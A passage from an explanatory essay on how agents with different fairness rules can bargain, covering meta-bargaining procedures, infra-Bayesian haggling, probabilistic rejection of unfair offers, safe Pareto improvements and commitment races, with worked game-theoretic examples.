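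But the procedure restricts which rules the agents can name. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* admits only rules that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and unaffected by changes of scale, and that respond to risk aversion in a certain way. Before bargaining starts, the condition on scale excludes the unweighted sum and equal gains. Without this condition, the second agent could name equal gains. It would then demand 3.43 at every stage, while a first agent using the Nash product would demand 6. Discarding options wouldn't change either demand, so the demands would never become compatible.

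Agents can also demand too little. If the first names the Nash product and the second names Kalai–Smorodinsky, they demand 6 and 2.61, and the procedure gives them those amounts, although B would give the second agent 3. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out that van Damme's procedure is not always Pareto-optimal and proposed a modified version that leads to the same conclusions. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, removed the restriction on rules, extended the approach to any number of players, and again arrived at the Nash product.

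Other procedures have different results. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes one in which equal gains is the only rule always in equilibrium. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992), the agents raise the disagreement point at each stage until it is Pareto-optimal. According to *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018), some mechanisms produce the outcomes of a wide range of bargaining rules when the players act in their own interest. In *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026), one agent proposes a set of options, which the other must either accept or answer with a set at least as large. The equilibria of this procedure always produce what the paper defines as a compromise.

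If an agent can predict which rule each procedure will select, it will favour the procedure that selects the rule it already prefers. In the main example, the first agent would rather use a procedure that selects the Nash product, which gives it 6, than one that selects equal gains, which gives it 3.43. The second agent has the opposite preference. Agreeing on a procedure is therefore about as hard as agreeing on a rule, unless the agents choose the procedure before they know what games they will play.

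Agents might converge on the Nash product because several separate models of negotiation lead to it. Treutlein cites a number of these, and *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024) mentions an older one by Zeuthen and Harsanyi, in which the players make a series of mutual concessions. An agent with no other information might reasonably guess that others will settle on the rule with the most independent derivations. But an agent that does better under another rule can still insist on that rule, and the number of derivations gives it no reason to stop.

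### Moving up a level

Soto raised this kind of objection with StrivingForLegibility, who had suggested that an agent could reward others for coordinating on what it considers fair. Soto asked why this should persuade an opponent, when the opponent could make an "even more meta" move and punish any notion of fairness too far from its own.

Suppose the first player in the concert game refuses to meet anyone who doesn't accept the sum. The second player can respond by refusing to meet anyone who punishes people for rejecting the sum. The first can then adopt a policy against agents who refuse for that reason. At each level, a player can either insist or give way, and the payoffs are like those for Firm and Yielding drivers. Moving up a level therefore doesn't give the players any new reason to choose compatible policies.

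Real agents can't keep this up forever, because their programs are finite and they have to act at some point. Whether they coordinate depends on whether their policies are compatible at the highest level they reach, and something they didn't bargain over has to ensure this. It could be a common program, as with Dai's two copies, a procedure their principals chose, a convention they learned from the same society, or a prior that makes each expect the other to cooperate. Soto accepts that agents will play their parts if each starts out confident enough that the others will, but he doubts that all reasonable priors give them that confidence.

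However, the agents don't need to share a principle of fairness. A stubborn agent and a flexible one can coordinate, as in the experiments, although the stubborn one gets the outcome it prefers. Van Damme's agents need to share a procedure but not a rule. So to avoid conflict, the agents' regress must end in compatible behaviour, but nothing guarantees that it will, and the behaviour need not be fair.

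### Haggling without a shared rule

*Infra-Bayesian haggling* develops an idea of Vanessa Kosoy's about how agents in a repeated game might reach a compatible arrangement by trial and error. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn to predict another agent only if its prior gives some probability to how that agent behaves, but two equally complex agents can't in general each include a full model of the other. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis avoids this problem by describing some of the other agent's behaviour and leaving the rest unspecified.

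In the simplest version, each hypothesis is a small machine with finitely many states. It specifies which moves the others might make after each of the agent's own moves, but gives no probabilities for them. "My opponent copies my last move" is one such hypothesis. Another, which can never be wrong, allows the others to do anything at all. The value of a hypothesis is the utility the agent can guarantee itself if the hypothesis is true. The agent then does the following:

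1. It keeps the hypotheses that are consistent with everything it has seen.
2. From these, it selects the ones with the highest value.
3. It picks one of them at random, in proportion to their prior probabilities.
4. It works out the best policy if that hypothesis is true.
5. It follows this policy until an observation contradicts the hypothesis, then returns to step 1.

An agent therefore begins with ambitious hypotheses and lowers its demands as those hypotheses fail. It doesn't need to know the other agents' utilities or share their priors.

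The post proves two propositions about what this achieves for a single agent. The first is that if one of its hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent's expected utility comes as close as desired to at least the value of that hypothesis. This holds because the agent tries the most valuable hypotheses first, and even a false one delivers roughly its predicted value while the observations remain consistent with it. The agent can lose utility when it switches hypotheses, but it has only finitely many, so these losses matter less as it becomes more patient. The proof assumes that the agent can always return to a hypothesis's starting state, which excludes opponents like Grim Trigger.

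The second proposition extends the guarantee to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by letting the agent consider more of them as it becomes more patient. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always available, so an agent can also expect at least what it could secure against hostile opponents.

Neither proposition shows that two such agents will cooperate with each other, and the post offers only conjectures about this. One concerns games with a single Pareto-optimal outcome, such as a stag hunt. The agents need a signal to start hunting together, so some of their hypotheses contain passwords. A password is a sequence of moves that, under the agent's hypothesis, leads the other agent to hunt stags from then on, as long as the first agent does too. If both agents happen to finish their passwords at the same time, both hypotheses appear correct and the agents keep hunting stags.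 The conjecture is that this becomes almost certain as the agents consider more hypotheses, provided they have enough passwords of different lengths.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent first supposes that it can always defect while the other always cooperates, which would be worth 3 per round. Both defect, so both hypotheses fail. Each then tries hypotheses in which it defects most of the time, then less often. If they lower their demands at about the same speed, they may arrive at mutual cooperation, worth 2 each. If one has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, it lowers its demands sooner and may accept a lopsided pattern, such as the earlier one worth 2.4 to one player and 1.2 to the other. If one lowers its demands much faster, it probably runs out of useful hypotheses and falls back on the one that allows anything, and both then defect and get 1.

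By the time the agents' demands become compatible, however, they may have accidentally ruled out the passwords they needed. The post suggests allowing small deviations in the passwords' final patterns so that more passwords remain available. It also conjectures that in two-player games in general, the agents end up either close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or with one playing its safest strategy and the other making the best reply.

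The post also considers two friends who prefer different pubs but would rather be together in either than alone. According to the post, they will probably go to one pub some of the time and the other the rest. But if one friend always goes to their favourite, the other learns to join them. An agent whose prior favours simple hypotheses is more likely to settle on simple arrangements, so similar priors could help agents find the same one.

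The agents don't share a social choice rule in any of these cases, and how quickly they lower their demands partly determines who gets what. An agent that concedes slowly does better against one that concedes quickly, but two that refuse to concede do badly. Kosoy accepts that if agents could choose how hard to haggle, they would face a game like Chicken. Haggling is therefore still subject to Soto's regress, though it lets agents that are only roughly alike coordinate.

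### Haggling with three or more agents

With more than two agents, some can form a coalition that excludes the rest. A coalition can lock in its members' demands once it can guarantee that they will be met no matter what the outsiders do. The remaining agents keep lowering their demands until they form coalitions of their own.

In one of the post's examples, three players each choose a partner. Suppose, for illustration, that two players who choose each other get 10 each while the third gets nothing, and that everyone gets 9 if no two choose each other. All three start by aiming for 10, and eventually two of them match and lock in their choice. If each player is equally likely to be left out, each expects about 6.7 from this process, although all three could have had 9 by avoiding a match. The process is therefore not Pareto-optimal, even though its final outcome is.

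Sometimes even the final outcome is not Pareto-optimal. In another example, Alice and Bob lock in a payoff they can guarantee themselves, although another outcome would be better for at least one of the three players and worse for none. Which coalitions can form is also a technical question, because what a coalition can guarantee when it randomises its moves depends on whether outsiders can match their moves to the result of the randomisation.

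Kosoy uses the term "haggling equilibria" for the points where haggling can end. Two-player games always have a Pareto-optimal one, but she doesn't know whether this holds for larger groups. She reviewed the post, disclosing that she was far from impartial, and described the argument that agents would reach these equilibria as informal and still lacking a rigorous conjecture.

Kosoy's reply to Dai's pessimism about UDT relies partly on this work. Dai had argued that a causal agent in a mostly updateless population would lose by becoming updateless. Kosoy considered a three-player version of the case. She expects three identical haggling agents to all cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the others, it may defect while they cooperate. A causal agent could therefore switch to a slow version of haggling and do no worse than before. But three agents with very different speeds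 may all end up defecting. While working through the case, Kosoy admitted that some of her earlier claims about haggling had been wrong.

Dai found Kosoy's account of the three-player case plausible if the mathematics works out, but was reluctant to become much more optimistic about UDT based on such an early approach. He also asked how an agent should choose its prior, and said an arbitrary choice would be unsatisfying. Kosoy replied that the choice is subjective, because no prior is best in every universe, but that reasonable measures of simplicity should lead to similar results.

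## Limiting the damage when the rules differ

Agents that have not settled on a common rule can give in some of the time, instead of always giving in or getting nothing. They should do so often enough to save part of the value, but not so often that others gain by demanding too much. Agents can also agree in advance on a less harmful outcome in case they fail to reach a deal, even without agreeing on what would be fair.

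### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Suppose one agent proposes how to divide $100 and another accepts or rejects the proposal, with both getting nothing if it is rejected. Each thinks it deserves $60, so the proposer offers $40. A responder that accepts every offer gives proposers a reason to offer almost nothing. A responder that rejects everything below $60 removes that reason, but gets nothing when it meets a proposer that honestly disagrees about what is fair.

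Eliezer Yudkowsky's solution is to accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer does not profit from making it. By the responder's standard, the proposer deserves $40 but is trying to keep $60. If the responder accepts with probability just under 2/3, the proposer expects just under 2/3 × $60 = $40, slightly less than it would have got by offering the responder $60. The responder expects about 2/3 × $40 = $26.67.

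In general, if the responder's rule would give the proposer a gain of F and the proposer demands D, the responder accepts with probability just under F/D. If the responder considers an even split fair, it accepts a demand for $60 with probability just under 5/6 and a demand for $90 with probability just under 5/9. The calculation is the same whether the proposer is greedy or has a different idea of fairness, so the responder doesn't have to find out which.

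Proposers can use the same method. Suppose a responder refuses anything below $60 and the proposer considers $50 fair. A proposer that made the best reply would offer $60, so the responder would gain by being stubborn. If the proposer instead offers $60 with probability just under 5/6, and otherwise makes an offer it knows the responder will refuse, the responder's expected payoff is just under $50.

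The method also works when the agents use different social choice rules. In the example used to compare scoring rules, Kalai–Smorodinsky gives the agents 6.52 and 2.61, while equal gains gives them 3.43 each. If the first agent offers the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome and the second uses equal gains, the second accepts with probability just under 3.43/6.52, or about 0.526. The first then expects just under 3.43 and the second about 1.37. To calculate that probability, the second agent must know what the offer is worth to the first and what the first gets if they fail to agree.

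The agents waste more money the further apart their ideas of fairness are. When both claim $60, they lose about $33 on average. When both claim $90, the responder accepts only one time in nine, and the average loss is about $89. They could learn from rejections and move closer together, but if an agent predictably concedes after a rejection, others have a reason to reject its offers.

### A fallback for failed handshakes

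StrivingForLegibility suggested a similar policy for programs that play Chicken on behalf of two owners, Alice and Bob. Alice's program first attempts a logical handshake. If that fails, it considers only policies that hold Bob's expected payoff slightly below what Alice's rule would have given him, and plays whichever of these is best for Alice. The penalty depends on how far Bob is from the outcome Alice considers fair, so he gains by moving towards it. Bob's program does the same using his own rule.

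Suppose Alice's rule selects the fair coin, which is worth 1.5 to each driver, but Bob's program always goes Straight. If Alice's program swerves with probability s, Bob expects 2s, so s must be below 3/4 to keep him below the 1.5 he would get from the coin. Her program therefore goes Straight with probability just over 1/4, which gives Bob just under 1.5. Alice expects just under 0.75, compared with 1 if she always swerved.

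If each driver lost 100 in a crash, Alice's program would only have to go Straight about 0.5% of the time to cancel Bob's advantage. Her expected payoff would be about 0.5, so the policy would reduce her payoff by about twice as much as before. Her loss never rises much above that, however bad the crash, because the worse the crash is, the less often her program has to go Straight to deter Bob.

Soto asked why Alice would want to go Straight after learning that Bob does. He suspected that she would have to value fairness, or what happens in counterfactual situations, for its own sake. StrivingForLegibility replied that the choice of a decision theory is itself strategic. Bob gains by committing if Alice always swerves for a committed driver, but if she uses the fallback, he does best by visibly playing his part of the outcome she considers fair. Alice might also exist only in Bob's reasoning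 about whether to commit, where her willingness to crash could deter him.

This is a good reason for Alice to adopt the policy if Bob chooses his program with hers in mind. If he commits without looking at hers, her policy can't influence him and she loses at least 0.25. Bob can use the same argument to justify always going Straight. The fallback therefore doesn't avoid the regress of policies about policies, but it does limit what he can gain from being stubborn.

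### Opponents that look like obstacles

A driver should swerve to avoid an oncoming boulder, because crashing can't deter a boulder. Wei Dai objected that this gives opponents an incentive to look like part of nature, or to avoid modelling other agents. Another commenter added that an opponent can send a representative with no authority to negotiate, as companies do with customer service staff.

Defenders of the policy replied that a driver should swerve for a natural boulder, but not for one that someone put in the road, or turned themselves into, because they expected drivers to swerve. The distinction is reasonable, but the driver may not be able to tell which kind of boulder it faces.

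Suppose it can't, and that opponents foresee its policy and disguise themselves as boulders whenever this pays. If the driver swerves for everything that looks like a boulder, all its opponents use the disguise and it gets 1 in every encounter. If it goes Straight slightly more than a quarter of the time, the disguise no longer pays. Its opponents then follow the coin, which is worth 1.5 to the driver, but it gets only about 0.75 when it meets a real boulder. If a share n of its encounters are with real boulders, resisting is better when

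1.5(1 − n) + 0.75n > 1,

which means n must be below 2/3. When real boulders are more common than that, an updateless driver swerves for all of them and accepts that some opponents will exploit this.

Dai also asked whether anyone could formulate the decision theory precisely enough to derive these outcomes mathematically. Nobody in the discussion offered a derivation.

### Two agents that limit each other

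If both agents use a fallback of this kind, what Alice's program should do depends on what Bob's does, and vice versa. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, gives conditions under which this circular problem has a solution.

Each player has a "fair set", which contains the outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited. This set can include outcomes in which the player exploits others. Each player must have at least one response that keeps the outcome in its fair set, whatever the other players do. These responses must form a convex set and must not jump as the others' behaviour changes. The post expresses this by requiring the fair set to consist of the fixed points of a Kakutani map, a type of function that assigns a set of responses to each situation. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees that the players' fair sets have at least one outcome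 in common. The players choose a common outcome such that no other common outcome is better for everybody.

The post illustrates this with the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, but lowers every payoff by 1. Under the original payoffs, if each player considers itself exploited only when the other gets more, the fair sets overlap where both cooperate with the same probability. The best such outcome is certain cooperation, which gives each player 2.

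Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 2.1 and the other 1.8. It refuses to let the other get more than 1.8, and lowers this limit by 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 2.1. The outcome is then acceptable to the first player if

u₂ ≤ 1.8 − 0.1(2.1 − u₁),

and to the second if the same holds with the players swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both conditions is about 1.77 each, which they get by cooperating with a probability of about 77%. Their inflated claims cost each of them 0.23.

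The sliding limit gives each player a reason to back down. With a fixed limit of 1.8, each would get 1.8 whether it insisted on its own division or accepted the other's. With the sliding limit, a player gets 1.8 if it accepts the other's division and 1.77 if it insists on its own. Exaggerating doesn't help against a modest opponent either. If only the first player makes the inflated claim and the second just refuses to get less than the first, both still get 1.77.

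A player that is too easily satisfied has no protection. In the post's last example, the second player considers any outcome fair if the second player cooperates in it. The second player then always cooperates, the first player can do anything, and the procedure doesn't determine which of the resulting outcomes they choose. Both could get 2, or the first player could get 3 and the second 0.

This approach can waste less than probabilistic rejection. Two agents that each claim $60 of the $100 could each hold the other to just under $40, for example by splitting the money evenly with a probability of just under 80% and otherwise taking nothing. With probabilistic rejection, one would expect about $40 and the other about $26.67. But to do better, the agents have to follow a joint procedure, whereas a single agent can reject offers at random on its own. Each agent also has to know how the others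 will act when it decides, and they need a way to choose between equally good common outcomes.

In Chicken, drivers who each refuse to let the other get more also need a shared coin, because without one the procedure gives each at most 0.75.

### Safe Pareto improvements

To use any of these methods, an agent needs its own idea of fairness so that it can judge how much is too much for the other side to get. Agents don't need one to make a safe Pareto improvement, which is a change in how they negotiate that leaves none of them worse off than their original way of negotiating would have, whatever its outcome. For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could hold a lottery for it, with each country's chance of getting the territory equal to its chance of winning the war. Neither country has to accept the other's claim, and both avoid the damage of a war.

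An ordinary contract is often harder to agree on. Suppose two drivers could sign a binding agreement to let a fair coin decide who swerves, which is worth 1.5 to each. If each expects the other to swerve without an agreement, each expects to get 2 by not signing, so neither signs and they crash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, identify such disagreement about the default outcome as the obstacle that safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid.

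The idea grew out of work on threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. An agent adopts a surrogate goal by building a successor that also cares about something the agent itself does not value. Suppose the successor minds the destruction of a worthless token as much as a real loss of 100. If destroying the token is easier for a threatener than causing the real loss, the threatener will threaten the token instead. The successor gives in as often as it would to threats of the real loss, so the threatener loses nothing, but the original agent suffers no real harm when a threat is carried out.

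Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a general theory in 2022, in which players appoint delegates without assigning probabilities to how they will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) introduces the problem with the example of someone who has to pick one of two games for Alice and Bob to play. If the games have several equilibria, that person can't predict the outcome of either. But the second game is the safer choice if it has the same structure as the first and each of its outcomes is better for both players than the corresponding outcome in the first.

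This reasoning assumes that if two games differ only in their labels and in the scales of the players' utilities, players will reach corresponding outcomes in both. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this assumption for games in which no action is strictly worse than another whatever the other players do. It seems reasonable for delegates who reason only about payoffs, though labels can influence people.

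Sauerberg and Oesterheld build such replacements from "token games". The players commit to real actions that depend on the result of a game with no direct consequences, then play that game. The replacement must keep the original structure while improving every outcome, and few games allow this. In Chicken, no replacement can improve on the outcomes where only one driver swerves, because they are already Pareto-optimal, and improving only the crash would change the structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore let players destroy some of their own utility, pay each other, or sign insurance-like contracts with an outsider. They report that these methods substantially outperform earlier ones in their experiments.

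### Renegotiation after a failure

Most agents have some idea of how others will behave. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) ask when such agents would each choose to adopt a safe Pareto improvement. The agents submit programs that can read one another, as in program equilibrium, but may have mistaken beliefs about one another's programs.

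In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get 0. Suppose each owner thinks the other's assistant will probably give in to a program that always picks one slot, but will otherwise insist on its own favourite. Each owner then does best by submitting a program that always picks that owner's favourite slot. If both do this, the programs pick different slots and both owners get 0.

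DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program, called its default, and a list of which outcomes it would replace with which improvements. It works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its default.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs played their defaults.
3. If both programs would replace that outcome with the same improvement, it plays its part of the improvement.
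4. Otherwise, it plays its part of the default outcome.

If both assistants choose slot 3 whenever their defaults would fail to produce a meeting, each owner gets 1 instead of 0 in those cases. When the defaults would produce a meeting, nothing changes. Switching from the defaults to these programs is therefore a safe Pareto improvement.

The owners could still insist on different improvements. One country might accept only a lottery that reflects its chance of winning the war, and the other only an even lottery. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it resembles the original disagreement about rules. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by having each program name a whole set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, a selection function picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal within the overlap. If they don't, the programs play their defaults.

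A program's set can depend on the other program. This matters because an extra outcome may be what keeps the negotiation with one opponent from failing, but with another opponent the selection function might pick that outcome over a better one.

The owners have to share a selection function, but DiGiovanni and colleagues treat the choice of function as a matter of convention, like the choice of a programming language. They argue that the owners have no reason to disagree about it, because the owners could reach the same outcome with a different function by naming sets that overlap only at that outcome. This is plausible if the owners expect one another to bargain equally hard under every function.

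### The Pareto meet minimum

The guarantee concerns the Pareto meet minimum, which gives each agent the lowest payoff it gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. In Chicken, each driver gets between 1 and 2 in these outcomes, so the Pareto meet minimum is (1, 1). In the earlier game with the Bach and Stravinsky concerts, they run from (4, 1) to (2, 2), so the Pareto meet minimum is (2, 1).

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an owner never expects to lose by enlarging its program's set in a particular way, and that if all owners do this, each gets at least its Pareto meet minimum. After a crash in Chicken, the first driver adds every outcome that gives the second exactly 1 and itself between 1 and 2. The second driver does the same with the roles reversed. Both sets now contain (1, 1), so the drivers can always agree on something at least that good. They can reach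 (1, 1) with a lottery in which each driver gets its way a third of the time and both swerve the remaining third.

The post *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains the result less formally, using the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia. They can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that gives each of them −50. The worst division for either country gives it 0, so the Pareto meet minimum is (0, 0). If both countries bargain exactly as they would have but replace war with (0, 0), the outcome changes only when bargaining fails, in which case each gets 0 instead of −50.

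An agent gives up no bargaining power by offering this much, because the other agent gets no more from the offer than it would by conceding completely. In Chicken, a driver gets 1 by conceding and also gets 1 when renegotiation follows a crash. If the first driver offered the second 1.3 after a crash, the second would have a reason to remove the first driver's favourite outcomes from its set and hold out for the 1.3. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore don't expect agents to offer more.

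Agents may get barely more than the guaranteed amount. Suppose each country believes that if it holds out, the other will almost certainly accept the most lopsided division. Each then proposes its own favourite outcome to replace war, and both get only the guaranteed amount. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that repeated renegotiation does not change this, even if each round has to improve on the last. An owner that expects a very generous offer in the final round does best to concede only a little in each earlier round, and two such owners finish barely above the Pareto meet minimum.

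How much the guarantee helps depends on the game. In the example with joint policies A, B and C, each agent's favourite gives the other 0. The Pareto meet minimum is therefore (0, 0), the same as the disagreement point, so the guarantee gains the agents nothing if they would otherwise simply part without agreeing. If the first agent has threatened to lower the payoffs to (−1, −3) when they fail to agree, the guarantee leaves the first agent 1 better off and the second 3 better off than if the threat were carried out.

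### What the guarantee assumes

In the 1990s the economist Matthew Rabin proved a similar guarantee for players who talk before a game and know one another's strategies. DiGiovanni and colleagues let the players be wrong about one another, but assume that they know everyone's payoffs, make perfectly credible commitments, and choose their programs independently and without seeing one another's choices. The selection function must also be "transitive", meaning that adding outcomes at least as good for everyone as the current choice never makes the new choice worse for anyone.

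The agents must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A program that doesn't renegotiate must treat a renegotiation program exactly as it would treat that program's default. Also, if an agent enlarges its set in the recommended way, the other agent must not respond by removing outcomes from its own set. The second condition is easier to accept because the enlargement gives the other agent no new way to gain at the first agent's expense.

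Even then, the theorem shows only that enlarging the set never lowers an agent's expected utility, so an agent might be indifferent and leave the set as it is. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that indifferent agents choose the larger set, on the grounds that more chances to agree are better, other things equal.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* explains that independent choice requires each agent either to believe that its commitment is negligible evidence about the others' commitments or to disregard such evidence, as a causal decision theorist would. Two similar updateless agents may do neither. The post lists agents with correlated choices among its open questions.

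### When a milder failure invites tougher bargaining

DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, describes a further danger. A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off if everyone bargains as they originally would have. But agents that expect failure to do little harm may bargain harder in the first place, just as insurance can make people less careful.

The earlier choice between Firm and Yielding shows how this can happen. Firm drivers always go Straight, while Yielding drivers follow the coin with each other but swerve for a Firm opponent. Suppose each driver thinks its opponent is Firm with probability 1/2. Without renegotiation, a Yielding driver expects 1.25 and a Firm driver expects 1, so both choose to be Yielding and get an average of 1.5 each by following the coin. If renegotiation turns every crash into (1, 1), a Firm driver expects 1.5 and a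 Yielding driver still expects 1.25, so both choose to be Firm and get 1 each. The guarantee holds, but both drivers would have done better without renegotiation.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses two conditions that an agent might impose before taking part. Participation independence requires the other agent to make the same demands as it would have made if the first agent had not taken part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter in one respect, because it requires the demands to be the same as if the other agent had known from the start that the first would not take part. Suppose an agent demands 60% of a resource from everyone, but only because it expects most opponents to renegotiate. If it had known that this opponent would not, it would have demanded 50%. Its demand satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence, and the same may be true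 of the two Firm drivers. DiGiovanni has not settled which condition agents should require, or how to define either precisely.

To check either condition, an agent has to know how the other agent would have behaved in a different situation. The programs in the theorem can work this out exactly because they can read one another, but real agents may not be able to. One question in the agenda is whether surrogate goals could avoid this problem, since verifying that an agent has changed its goals might be easier than verifying everything it would have done otherwise.

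The assumption that nobody punishes renegotiation may also fail. An agent worried about exploitation might avoid studying its opponent in detail and base its demands on something crude, such as whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It could then demand more from opponents that do. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges that the published algorithm offers its fallback to any program willing to renegotiate in the right format, so an opponent has little to lose by negotiating more aggressively. Withholding the fallback from opponents that do this appears to be an easy fix, but nobody has yet confirmed formally that it works.

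When agents commit one after another, an early commitment can influence later ones. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument does not depend on simultaneous choice, but says that this needs more precise checking. The Center worries that early AI systems, or the people who run them, could make crude commitments that prevent their successors from using safe Pareto improvements.

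### What the agents still have to agree on

The methods differ in how much they protect and in what they require the agents to have in common:

| Method | What it guarantees | What it still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic rejection | An excessive demand earns slightly less than a fair one by the responder's standard | Knowledge of the demander's payoffs and of what happens after a rejection |
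| Fallback program | A stubborn opponent gets slightly less than the agent's own rule would give it | A way to lower the opponent's payoff, and an opponent that considers the program before it commits |
| Nonexploited bargaining | No agent ends up with an outcome it considers exploitative | A joint procedure, mutual knowledge of actions, and a way to break ties |
| Renegotiation | Each agent gets at least its Pareto meet minimum | Readable programs, a common format and selection function, and confidence that others will not punish renegotiation |

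Only renegotiation guarantees an agent a minimum payoff without requiring it to have a standard of fairness. Probabilistic rejection and the fallback program limit the other agent's gain, but the agent that uses them can still do badly. For example, an opponent that never concedes can keep Alice's payoff below 0.75 in Chicken. However, these two methods are the only ones in the table that an agent can adopt without the other agent agreeing to anything.

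The Pareto meet minimum could also serve as the disagreement point for a group that does share a rule, as in Diffractor's 2022 bargaining solution. In the example with A, B and C, this would make the first agent's threat useless. The threat moves the ordinary disagreement point to (−1, −3), but it doesn't change any Pareto-optimal outcome, so the Pareto meet minimum stays at (0, 0) and the Nash product still selects B. An agent that could get more than its Pareto meet minimum on its own would have reason to object to this disagreement point, and the first agent would prefer the ordinary one, under which its threat benefits it.

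## Commitment races and the cost of thinking about other agents

Logical handshakes, penalties for stubborn opponents and safe Pareto improvements all work better when agents learn about one another's policies. But an agent that expects to be worse off if it learns about the others' policies may commit before doing so. If several agents do this, they may never choose a joint policy.

### How a race starts

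Daniel Kokotajlo described this danger in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. Such an agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to credible threats, unless it has a reputation to protect. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out its steering wheel wins.

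Suppose the second driver always makes the best reply to what it knows. If it sees the first driver throw out the wheel, it swerves and gets 1. If it had missed this and gone Straight, it would have got 0, so the information helps once the wheel is gone. But the first driver only threw out the wheel because the second was watching. If the first had known that the second would go Straight and could not receive messages, it would have swerved, and the second would have got 2. The second driver's ability to learn of a commitment therefore lowers its payoff from 2 to 1, because it gives the first driver a reason to commit.

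The second driver could avoid this loss by committing first. Here "first" refers to what an agent knew when it committed, not to clock time, as in Demski's account of logical time. An agent can learn about a commitment by working out what the other will do, so thinking can hurt it as much as watching. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. Agents therefore have a reason to do it early, before they have thought about much. If both drivers commit to going Straight without knowing about the other's commitment, they crash.

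Commitments to resist bullying can end just as badly. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands too much, but one defines "too much" by the Nash solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they go to war. The two solutions can differ only slightly, but each agent has bound itself to treat the excess as bullying. With joint policies A, B and C, the first agent would claim 6.52 where the second allows 6, and the second would claim 3 where the first allows 2.61.

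Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who see this coming will not simply wait. They will weigh the benefits of further thought against those of committing early, and the race will make them commit sooner than is good for them collectively. He compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a pot of money grow or ending the game and taking the larger share. Both do well if they wait, but each would like to stop just before the other does.

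He also considers the objection that ruinous threats are fairly rare in human society. He answers that people find it hard to bind themselves for life, while a program can alter its own code, and that people do fight destructive wars, especially under anarchy. He is not certain that the problem is big. His argument is weakest where agents meet often, because a reputation for giving in then hurts an agent in later encounters, though repeated games also have equilibria that favor one side.

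### What an agent gives up by learning

Soto describes a more general trade-off in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its actions depend on a piece of information can adapt them to its situation, but it also gives some control over those actions to others who can predict or influence that information.

He illustrates this with a version of counterfactual mugging that uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, Omega pays the agent $1,000, provided the agent would have paid had the digit been even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit assigns each case a probability of ½, so a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. An agent that knows the digit is even, and acts on this, refuses to pay. An agent that expects to meet Omega therefore has a reason not to let its actions depend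 on the digit. But it also has reasons to learn the digit, which might be useful in mathematics or, in Soto's example, on a quiz show.

If the agent knew that only Omega and the quiz host would bring up the digit, it could plan to use the digit with the host and ignore it with Omega. But agents usually can't list in advance every situation in which a fact will help or hurt them, and they may not have thought of the fact yet.

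Soto points out that an agent who learns everything first and then decides which information to use faces the same problem in making that decision. Others can exploit the decision if it depends on what the agent has learned, and otherwise the agent is being updateless. For example, a driver who learns that the other driver has committed, and then decides that this is the kind of fact to act on, will still swerve.

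Many decision theories fall between updating on everything and updating on nothing. One agent might update on the digits of π but not on its opponents' commitments, and another might do the reverse, so neither is more updateless than the other. Soto and Demski built a framework that learns about mathematics as it runs, hoping to reconcile learning with bargaining power. The framework leaves what exactly to update on as a free parameter, which an agent has to set using its prior. If the agent expects its opponents to back down, it should ignore their commitments, and if it expects them to be stubborn, it should respond to those commitments. It could study its opponents to find out which is true, but it is still deciding whether to let its actions depend on what it learns about them.

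Competition between agents might favour one setting over another, but Soto finds it unclear which. Committing early is risky, and he compares agents that do it to gamblers who maximise their expected wealth and tend to go broke sooner than more cautious ones. But agents that always respond might lose most of their resources to those that exploit them.

### Not updating on one's own computations

The agent in Soto's example could find the digit of π by thinking alone. An agent is logically updateless if it does not update even on the results of its own computation. Such an agent still pays Omega after working out that the digit is even, because it judges its policies by the probabilities it had before the calculation. The proof-based agent that gave way to a human in Chicken was not logically updateless.

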